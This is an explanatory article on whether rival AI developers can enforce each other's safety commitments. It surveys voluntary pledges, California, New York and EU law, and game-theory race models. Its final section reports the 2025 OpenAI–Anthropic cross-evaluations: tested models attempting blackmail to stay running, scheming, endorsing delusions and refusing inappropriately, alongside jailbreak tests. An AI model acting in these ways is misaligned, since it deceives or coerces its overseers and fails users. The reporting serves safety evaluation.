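# Rival AI developers policing competitors' safety commitments

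## What AI developers have promised and who checks

In July 2025 safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for releasing its model Grok 4 without publishing a report on how it had tested the model for danger. All three companies are frontier developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable of their day. Since 2023 most frontier developers have made voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law requires them to keep. California, New York and the European Union have since turned parts of those promises into law. No one is formally responsible for checking the rest. Governments, non-profit groups, journalists and the companies' own staff do some of the checking, and so do competitors, who have the expertise to notice a breach and a commercial reason to talk about it. Competitive monitoring means one developer,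 or its staff, detecting another developer's safety failings and publicising or reporting them. Whether it can enforce safety norms, or mainly helps companies attack each other, depends first on what exactly the companies promised.

### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card is the report a developer publishes on one model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Some firms call it a model card, the older name. Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing*, a page from the time of its Claude 2 model, lists a card's usual contents as intended purpose, limitations, training data and performance. The company also promised there to publish a card with every future release. Cards now cover more, and outside readers consult them mainly for the tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model gives real help to someone making a pathogen or can break into computer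 networks unaided.

A safety framework is a standing document that covers all of a developer's models. It sets out which dangers the developer tests for and what the developer will do when a model crosses a threshold, such as adding safeguards, tightening security or holding back the release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three early frameworks. It found that all three provided for tests meant to draw out a model's full capabilities, typically during training and before and after deployment, and that all three set conditions for halting work if the safeguards proved insufficient. The three companies said only that they intended to explore outside oversight, and they kept the right to revise their frameworks as they learned more.

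A developer uses a model card to show that it applied its safety framework to a given model, and a missing card is the easiest breach for an outsider to spot. Anyone can check online whether a card was published when the model was released. A critic needs expert knowledge and detailed information to show that a company's biosecurity tests were too weak, and only an insider or an intruder is likely to discover that a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) are poorly protected. Still, whether a card exists is limited evidence, since a developer may have run every test it promised without writing them up, or may publish a long card on tests that were no good.

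### Three rounds of promises

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced the first round of commitments, from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). The White House announced commitments from eight more that September (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). xAI, which Musk had unveiled only that summer, was in neither group.

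The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to include the safety evaluations the company had run, the model's significant limitations, its effects on matters such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could leave out dangerous-capability results where publishing them would be irresponsible. They also promised "internal and external red-teaming", which means attacking a model to find out how it fails, and said they would draw on independent experts for every major release within scope.

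Both promises apply only to models "within scope", meaning those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover practically every leading model released since then. If it means the day of release, they don't cover a model that only matches the best competitor. The text also sets no deadline for a report, so a company whose card is three weeks late can say that it is coming. The companies intended the promises to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, but didn't specify whether a single state's law would count.

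xAI joined the second round of commitments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is dated 21 May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), that lists sixteen organisations, including xAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025.

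Each signatory's main commitment was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The signatory had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep its models' risks below them, and "in the extreme" refrain from developing or deploying a model at all. The signatories defined frontier AI to include models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so the commitments also cover a company that only catches up with the leaders.

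The Seoul text is looser on reporting than its predecessor. Signatories affirmed a list of current best practices, including external red-teaming and public reporting of a model's capabilities and limitations. In paragraph VII they promised "public transparency on the implementation" of their risk management, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. In paragraph VIII they promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models. The Seoul text does not require a system card for each release, let alone one on release day. A critic can fairly call a missing card a breach of the spirit of the commitments, and of the best practices the company affirmed, but the company can argue that it did not breach the wording.

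The host governments also set up no procedure for deciding such an argument. In July 2025, in the week xAI released Grok 4, a British minister answered a parliamentary question about what the government was doing to make signatories honour the promises. The minister replied that the government expected them to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was continuing discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

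The third and latest round is American again, and it followed a run of incidents in which developers' own models had broken into outside systems during tests. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The document itself bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of its wording. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

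1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) in training and in use, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal;
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
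4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and sees that the company deals with the issues.

The accord goes further on outside testing than any commitment from 2023 or 2024, since an auditor who examines a company's controls sees more than an expert the company invites to attack one model. It is weaker than those commitments on public reporting, because the auditor reports to the board committee and none of the four layers obliges a company to publish the findings. A signatory could therefore honour the accord in full without competitors or anyone else outside the company learning anything about its models.

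The accord carries no penalty either, and it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Amodei described the pact as only "a start", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the presidential adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members.

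The six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an account of the White House announcement by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for the minimum standards. These dates make a broken promise easier to see, at least where a company names its auditor, but they do not guarantee that the auditor is any good. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors and called the gap a giant loophole. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of this sort, which is a reason for some caution about the argument but does not refute it.

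### What has become law

California legislated first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The legislature justified the act in its opening findings by saying that leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

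GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must do four things that were previously voluntary.

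- It must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, among them risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
- It must comply with that framework.
- It must publish a transparency report before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, or at the same moment. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third parties took part. A system card with this information in it satisfies the law.
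- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, though statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt.

The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. A company can therefore leave bias, privacy and most everyday harms out of its report without breaking this law. It may also redact trade secrets and security details if it describes the kind of information it removed and why.

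The earlier promises left room to argue about when the missing model card was due, and SB 53 settles that question of timing. The law is weaker than it looks on outside testing, because a developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they were involved, but no clause requires anyone outside the company to test the model. A developer must also follow its own framework, but because it writes that framework itself, it can promise little and so have little to breach. It can also rewrite a promise it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes its reasons.

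A violation costs up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue to collect. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to fall under the heavier duties.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is the law most similar to California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the two as a guide to where American policy on frontier models may be going. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

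The European Union's AI Act has the largest penalties. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing "systemic risk", to evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. From 2 August 2026 the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and brings in independent evaluators unless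 the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. Developers publish only summaries of the frameworks and reports, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk.

### Detection, accusation and sanction

Enforcing any of these texts takes three steps. Somebody has to detect the breach, somebody has to accuse the developer of it, in public or before an authority, and a sanction has to follow. A sanction here means any harm the developer suffers because the breach became known, from bad press to a fine. Different people are equipped for different steps. Watchdogs, in the table below, are non-profit bodies that sell no competing model and track whether developers keep their promises.

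| | Detection | Accusation | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Receive incident reports and confidential risk summaries; can question developers | Name the company or open a case | Fines under state and EU law; none for breaking a voluntary commitment |
| Watchdogs | Compare published cards and frameworks with the promises | Publish findings; write to regulators | Damage to reputation |
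| Journalists | Read the same documents; receive leaks | Publish | Damage to reputation |
| Staff | See test results and decisions that never leave the company | Report to managers or officials; talk to the press | Resignation; damage to reputation |
| Competitors | Read the public documents; try out the released model | Speak publicly; complain to an authority | Damage to reputation; winning away customers and recruits |

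Employees are best placed to know whether a developer is keeping its safety commitments, but they also risk the most by reporting that it isn't. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior. The law does not list journalists or competitors as recipients.

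Only governments can impose a penalty that does not depend on anyone else's reaction, and they gave themselves no power to do so for the voluntary commitments. Enforcing those commitments therefore depends entirely on accusation. A watchdog or competitor that points out a missing model card has to hope that customers, job candidates, investors or legislators care enough to act against the company. A competitor also has to persuade listeners who know it stands to gain.

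## When a competitor gains by reporting a breach

Before a competitor has to convince anyone, it must decide whether to make an accusation at all. It can publicise the breach, raise it privately or keep quiet. A simple inequality sets out what the decision depends on. A developer speaks publicly when

p·g > c + r·v

- p is the chance that the accusation has an effect, such as customers leaving or a regulator opening a case.
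- g is what the accuser itself gains if that happens.
- c is the direct cost of speaking, which includes staff time and legal advice.
- r is the chance that the accused retaliates by publicising the accuser's own failings.
- v is the damage those failings would then do to the accuser.

The inequality is only an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented. It also treats a company as a single decision-maker, but individual researchers sometimes speak for themselves, for reasons that have little to do with sales.

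Take p = 0.2, g = 10, c = 0.5 and r = 0.5, with gains and costs in millions of dollars. The accuser can expect to gain 0.2 × 10 = 2. If v = 2, it can expect to lose 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so it reports the breach. If v = 4, the expected loss is 2.5, so it stays silent. The expected gain and loss are equal at v = 3.

A developer with v = 4 may have seen the same breach as one with v = 2 and may be able to prove it equally well, but it keeps quiet only because its own record is worse. If all the leading developers have published system cards late or skipped tests, v is high for each of them, and they may all keep quiet about one another. A developer that has put its own system cards in order risks less by attacking those that haven't.

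The inequality leaves out the benefit to the public. Suppose that exposing the breach would be worth 100 to everyone else, because the accused would then have to test its next model properly. The developer with v = 4 still says nothing, so the public loses an expected benefit of 20 while the developer avoids an expected net loss of only 0.5. Competitors will also tend to report the wrong breaches. They gain more when the accused sells to the same customers, so a close competitor that publishes a model card late can attract more criticism than a firm in another market that tests recklessly.

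Whether an accusation is true affects a developer's incentive to make it only by changing p or c. Where listeners can't check a claim, a false accusation may be about as likely to work as a true one, and the developer with v = 2 then profits from making it. Its expected surplus is 0.5, so only a larger expected loss of credibility would deter it. Competitors acting on commercial motives alone may therefore make too few true accusations and too many false or exaggerated ones.

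### Whether rivalry brings out the truth

A more hopeful view, familiar from courtrooms, is that two self-interested sides will each dig up whatever hurts the other and together give the judge all the facts. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when this is right. They assume that the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but can't profitably invent one.

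The first result is that competition may be unnecessary for disclosure. A strategic listener who knows which facts matter and what each party wants can treat silence as an admission. A developer with excellent safety results would be glad to publish them, so a developer that publishes nothing probably has worse ones. One with middling results then has to publish too, or the listener will group it with the worst. The same reasoning applies to each lower level of results, until only the developer with the worst has nothing to gain by publishing.

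Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between informants is generally not enough to produce a good decision when the listener is naive or poorly informed. It can reduce or even remove the need for an expert listener if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the listener is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, a good decision requires both competing informants and a listener who treats them with sophisticated scepticism.

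AI developers meet these conditions unevenly. A missing system card is easy to verify, but if a rival criticizes the quality of a company's tests, the rival can exaggerate and the company can deny it, and outsiders have no way to tell whom to believe.

Evidence can be useful even if it is possible to fake. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico models a legal process in which people's fines depend on the evidence they present, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how they behaved. People gain by behaving well because good evidence then costs them less to produce. A system card plausibly works this way, since a developer that ran its tests already has the results, while one that skipped them must run them late or invent results, at the risk of violating SB 53. A competitor that demands to see the card therefore has a stronger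 case than one that asserts the tests were bad.

A developer can benefit when customers distrust a competitor, but it has much less reason to publicize a weakness that both companies share. If every developer relies on the same kind of test and the test is unreliable, each of them loses when the public learns of it. Rivalry is therefore a good way to expose differences between developers but a poor way to expose their shared weaknesses, which may well be more dangerous.

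Listeners also differ in how much they can infer from a missing document. The officials at the European Commission who receive confidential safety reports can probably tell what a gap in one means. Most customers don't know that a developer promised a card, so they can infer nothing from its absence, and an accusation is useful to them simply because it tells them the promise existed. The exception for a listener who cares about the parties' welfare hardly applies, because a regulator is supposed to serve the public and a customer looks after itself. The case for competitive monitoring is therefore strongest when one close competitor points out another's missing document to people who understand why it matters.

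### Waiting for someone else to speak

An accuser pays the whole cost of an accusation but usually keeps only part of the gain. Suppose customers who leave the accused company would spread evenly among five competitors, giving each a fifth of a total gain of 10. With a 0.2 chance of success, each competitor's expected gain from speaking is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the direct cost of 0.5. So none of them speaks, including any with a clean record and no reason to fear retaliation, even though one accusation would give the group an expected gain of 2 for a cost of 0.5.

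Even when a competitor's share of the benefit would outweigh the burden of reporting a breach, that competitor does better still if someone else makes the accusation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "second-order free-rider" for a player that keeps its own safety pledge but leaves others to punish those who break theirs.

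The free-rider problem is smallest for the accused developer's closest competitor, which picks up most of the customers who leave. But listeners also have the most reason to doubt that competitor's motives. A developer with little to gain would be more believable, though it has less reason to report the breach.

### One reputation for the whole industry

A successful accusation can also hurt the accuser. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, argue that firms in an industry share a reputation much as fishing crews share a fishery. They draw on the economist Jean Tirole, who traced collective reputations to outsiders' imperfect view of individual behaviour. Customers who can't tell careful developers from careless ones will think less of both after bad news about either. Firms may also share sanctions, either for the same reason or because a regulator finds a single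 rule easier to administer. Barnett and King cite a study in which one pharmaceutical company's drug recall lowered the value of 50 competitors' shares by 1%, and they found a comparable effect in their own data after accidents at chemical plants.

In the inequality, this spillover reduces g. Suppose a successful accusation wins the accuser 10 in new business but costs it 3 because some customers now distrust AI in general. The net gain is 7, and the expected gain falls to 1.4. The developer with v = 2 would otherwise have reported the breach at a cost of 1.5, so it now keeps quiet.

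Barnett and King also argue that a major crisis makes the problem worse, because observers then read minor events as signs of a larger danger. If they are right, the developers' admissions in 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems made public accusations riskier for everyone in the industry. Those incidents also gave each developer more reason to want the others to behave, because the next failure might hurt all of them. A developer in that position may prefer to complain privately, so public silence is weak evidence that competitors don't care.

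Firms can also try to escape a shared reputation by signaling that they are better than their rivals. Barnett and King explain that such a signal is credible only if careless firms find it too expensive, someone independent checks it, and outsiders can reward or punish firms individually. A developer that says "we published our card and they didn't" is trying to do the same at lower cost. Its success depends on whether the audience hears a comparison between two companies or another story about dangerous AI.

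Some experimental evidence suggests that people do generalise in this way. For *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 people read about an assistant at work, described as either a chatbot or a human. When the assistant downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, readers thought worse of it and of its whole group, whether chatbots or human assistants. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the group was "AIs" or "humans". Readers still thought worse of AIs in general when the AI misbehaved, but they did not think worse of humans in general when the human did. The stories were invented and concerned individual assistants rather than companies, and the researchers did not ask whether anyone would cancel a subscription. Still, the results suggest that a developer would be unwise to assume its competitors' failures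 won't hurt its own reputation.

### Models of an AI race with punishment

The Anh Han of Teesside University and colleagues have modelled what happens when safe developers can punish unsafe ones at a loss to themselves. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try a strategy at random, rather than calculating the best one. From this, the researchers work out the share of time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

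*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) builds on a race model from the group's earlier paper, *To regulate or not* (2019). Two developers compete over many rounds. A safe developer pays a cost each round and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and advances at a higher speed, s. They divide each round's market income in proportion to speed. The first to finish takes a large prize, or they split it if they tie. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

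The paper's main settings are a speed of 1.5 for unsafe developers, an average race of 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000, a market income of 4 per round and a safety cost of 1. If the risk of disaster for a developer that is unsafe throughout is 60%, its formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| A safe developer earns | 51 | 0.6 |
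| An unsafe developer earns | 61 | 31 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other developer does, yet two safe developers earn 51 each and two unsafe ones only 31. Almost all of these earnings come from the prize. Market income never exceeds 2.4 per developer per round, so speed and the risk of disaster determine the outcome.

A population of safe developers earns more than a population of unsafe ones when the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33% at these settings. Copying leads the population to safety without outside help only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the developers would all be better off safe, but copying leads them to become unsafe. Below 33%, they are better off unsafe, and Han and colleagues call this range the innovation zone.

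The paper then adds a third kind of player, a punisher, which always develops safely. When its opponent has been unsafe, the punisher slows the opponent in the next round but also gives up some of its own speed. The paper's real-world examples include reporting misconduct to authorities and the media, and refusing to collaborate.

Punishment helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%, and it can help even if the punisher loses as much speed as it takes away. If each side loses at least 1.5, neither can finish, so the unsafe developer never collects the prize and punishers have the advantage over unsafe developers throughout this range. A milder penalty gives punishers the advantage only at the higher risks in the range. In the standard games about cooperation, by contrast, punishment works only if the punisher loses far less than the punished. The free-rider problem also arises here. When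 everyone is safe, there is nobody to punish, so safe developers that would never punish do just as well as punishers and can replace them by chance. Unsafe developers then spread again until punishers push them back.

Problems arise when punishment slows the punisher a little and its target a lot. If the punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed and removes 1 from its opponent's, it advances at 0.7 and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the careful developer wins the race. Punishers can then displace unsafe developers even where the risk of disaster is below 33% and the population would, in the model, earn more by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. It occurs at the settings where punishing a competitor is also a good way to beat it, and the harm doesn't require anyone in the model to lie.

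The collective good in the model, however, is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out users and bystanders. If a disaster hurt them too, unsafe development would do more harm than that average includes, and some of what the model classes as useful innovation would not be useful.

Han and colleagues compare punishment with rewards, where a safe player speeds up another safe player but loses some of its own speed. Rewards don't suppress innovation in the low-risk zone. In the middle zone, they are generally less effective than punishment, and players who give rewards always do worse than safe players who accept them but give none. They recommend preferring rewards while the risk is unknown and strong sanctions once it is clearly high. AI developers accusing each other in 2026 can't agree on which of these situations they are in.

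A second way to avoid over-regulation is to punish only broken promises. In Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments, two developers can agree beforehand to be safe, and a punisher acts only against a partner that breaks the agreement. Developers that openly refuse to promise go unpunished, and they become dominant when risk is low. At intermediate risk, developers that promise and punish become dominant, and at high risk most developers are safe without any agreement. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. When punishing hurts the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that promise and then cheat survive. Han and colleagues suggest attacking their public reputation as a remedy.

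The arrangement resembles competitive monitoring of the Seoul commitments, which only signatories can break. Awkwardly, the punishers in this model develop safely only when their partner has promised to do so too, rather like developers whose safety frameworks allow weaker safeguards if a competitor lacks comparable ones.

### What the race models leave out

In these models, the punisher sees every unsafe round, has always been safe towards the player it punishes, and imposes a penalty that takes effect automatically. In the inequality, p is therefore 1 and v is 0. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a company might slow a competitor down for nefarious reasons, and give cyberattacks as an example, but they consider only safe players responding to real misconduct. The models therefore show what honest punishment could achieve in a race, but give no reason to expect competitors to be honest.

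They also assume that punishment slows its target. A news story about a missing system card may embarrass a developer without delaying its next model. *To regulate or not* included a milder sanction, in which an unsafe developer risks being exposed each round and losing that round's payoff. Han and colleagues report that adding this to their model leaves the results unchanged. That makes sense because the most a developer can lose is a round's market income, while the prize is worth up to 150 per round to an unsafe winner. If a real accusation brings its target a week of bad press, it is closer to this sanction than to a punishment that slows development.

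An accusation's effect depends on its audience, which later models include. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), users choose between paying for a media outlet that investigates and using a free one whose verdicts are no better than a coin toss. Investigative reporting can sustain safe products if it is accurate enough and neither reporting nor safety costs too much. Even so, at the paper's baseline settings, where the investigating outlet is right 90% of the time, 38.6% of about 1.17 million starting conditions ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to buy. Once most products are safe, users stop paying for information and buy anything, so unsafe developers return and investigative reporting becomes valuable again.

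A competitor is a knowledgeable informant and free to the public, but it is biased, and Correia da Fonseca and colleagues leave bias to future work. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer to this case by modelling self-interested commentators, who gain reputation for correct recommendations, lose it for wrong ones, and investigate only if they benefit from doing so. A developer that expects to comment on its competitors for years might have a similar reason to be accurate, but unlike the commentators in the model, it also has its own product to sell.

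Han's models also simplify by assuming that a disaster harms only the unsafe winner, which loses its earnings. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends a version of the race to more than two companies, also keeps the risk private. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) instead makes the hazard common to all developers. Each developer then has a reason besides market share to object to a reckless competitor, though it would still prefer that somebody else do the objecting. In that model, removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and coordinated developers. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't slow the race in the model, because each company can still put as much of its computing power into research as it likes. Competitors could therefore police every audit and report that the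 accord calls for without reducing the main source of danger, which is the contest for the prize.

The calculations also use artificial populations, typically of a hundred players, any of whom may meet any other, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that the need for sanctions falls when some players have many more connections than others.

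Real people can also respond to a competitor's breach by copying it, an option the simpler models omit. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds, in which unsafe development was again 1.5 times as fast. They expected people to behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. An exploratory analysis of 338 participants' choices showed that they were more likely to be unsafe after their opponent had been, and that falling behind tended to make them less safe. Participants could not punish each other, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have done so. The results do suggest that publicly accusing a competitor is risky when no sanction follows, because other developers learn that the breach went unpunished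 and may copy it.

Any such response, whether punishing or copying, requires a developer to know what its competitor is doing, and so do milder strategies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that may slow down for safety. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either that research or the other firm catches up. To follow that rule, a firm has to know how far ahead it is.

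## What competitors can and cannot see of each other's safety work

A developer can look up when a competitor released a model and whether a system card came with it. It can also buy access to the model and test it as any customer could. It cannot see most of the competitor's other safety work.

| Possible breach | What a competitor can observe | Who would know more |
|---|---|---|
| A system card or safety framework is missing or late | The dates of release and publication | Staff, who know whether anyone ran the tests |
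| A released model gives dangerous help | The model's answers | The developer's testers, who know whether they saw it coming |
| A product lacks the safeguards its maker described | Whether harmful requests get through | Engineers, who know whether a filter failed or never existed |
| A card leaves out bad test results | Nothing, unless someone leaks them | Staff and outside testers under contract |
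| Staff use a risky unreleased model inside the company | Nothing | Staff and any inspectors on the premises |
| Security is weak, or a test environment leaks | Nothing, until an intrusion comes to light | Security staff and victims, though sometimes neither |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes training problems, and a response to them, that a competitor could have missed even after testing every public Claude model that spring. In April, the company froze all changes to its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns, for roughly a month. It had found, among other faults, that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to conceal its thinking. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems.

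### What a competitor knows that a journalist doesn't

A journalist can discover a missing card, such as Grok 4's, as easily as a competitor can. When a card has been published, a competitor can judge it better because its researchers have run similar tests. They know roughly how long the work takes, what a strong model tends to score and which awkward test the card leaves out. If their own model began to give useful help with pathogens at a certain level of ability, they have reason to doubt another developer that reports no such trouble at the same level.

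They can also run large-scale tests of each other's models without inside access. Anthropic has described a study, led by researchers on its fellowship programme with colleagues from Thinking Machines Lab, that put models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI through more than 300,000 scenarios. Each scenario forced a choice between two principles the model was supposed to follow, and the models often chose differently, even when they came from the same company. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes four kinds of failure in frontier models working as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

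A developer that tests a competitor's model is also that competitor's customer, so it depends on the competitor to keep selling it access and to set the terms of use. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025 because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken the terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

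### The mutual tests of 2025

That same month the two companies published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's public models over the summer. They released their findings simultaneously, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public API, the paid connection that any programmer can use. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests, so each tester saw a little more than an ordinary customer would, but nothing unreleased.

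OpenAI's tests covered four areas. The first was whether a model follows the instructions of the business deploying it when a user tries to override them. Both Claude models scored a perfect 1.000 at protecting a secret password, matching o3, and they beat every OpenAI model at handling direct conflicts between the business's instructions and the user's.

OpenAI tested the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, using 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures, they concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader mistakenly marking some of Claude's subtler refusals as compliance. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that Claude was easier to jailbreak. However, asking how people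 did something harmful "in the past" did work on the Claude models more often than on o3.

In the tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. They made few errors as a result, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers on questions about real people, along with more false ones. The last tests covered scheming, where a model takes a forbidden action or lies about what it has done. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Each company had a reasoning model among the best performers and another among the worst.

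Anthropic relied more on automated investigators. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of its report, describes 50 investigations per model, each lasting about 100 turns of conversation, along with scenarios researchers built by hand. On most measures o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The other three OpenAI models were much more willing than Claude to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Every model from both companies would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong enough motive. All of them sometimes endorsed a user's delusions, Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most often. o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of the most extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic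 was somewhat worried about misuse and flattery with every model except o3, but it was not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control with any of them.

Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. OpenAI noted that it knew its own models far better than Anthropic's and had developed nearly all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, which makes comparison difficult. The tests were also deliberately harsh and could not show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had done much of the summarising and scoring, which might bias the results. Most of Anthropic's tests used a format that was poorly suited to OpenAI's API and may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests also required writing the opening words of the model's reply, which OpenAI doesn't let outsiders do.

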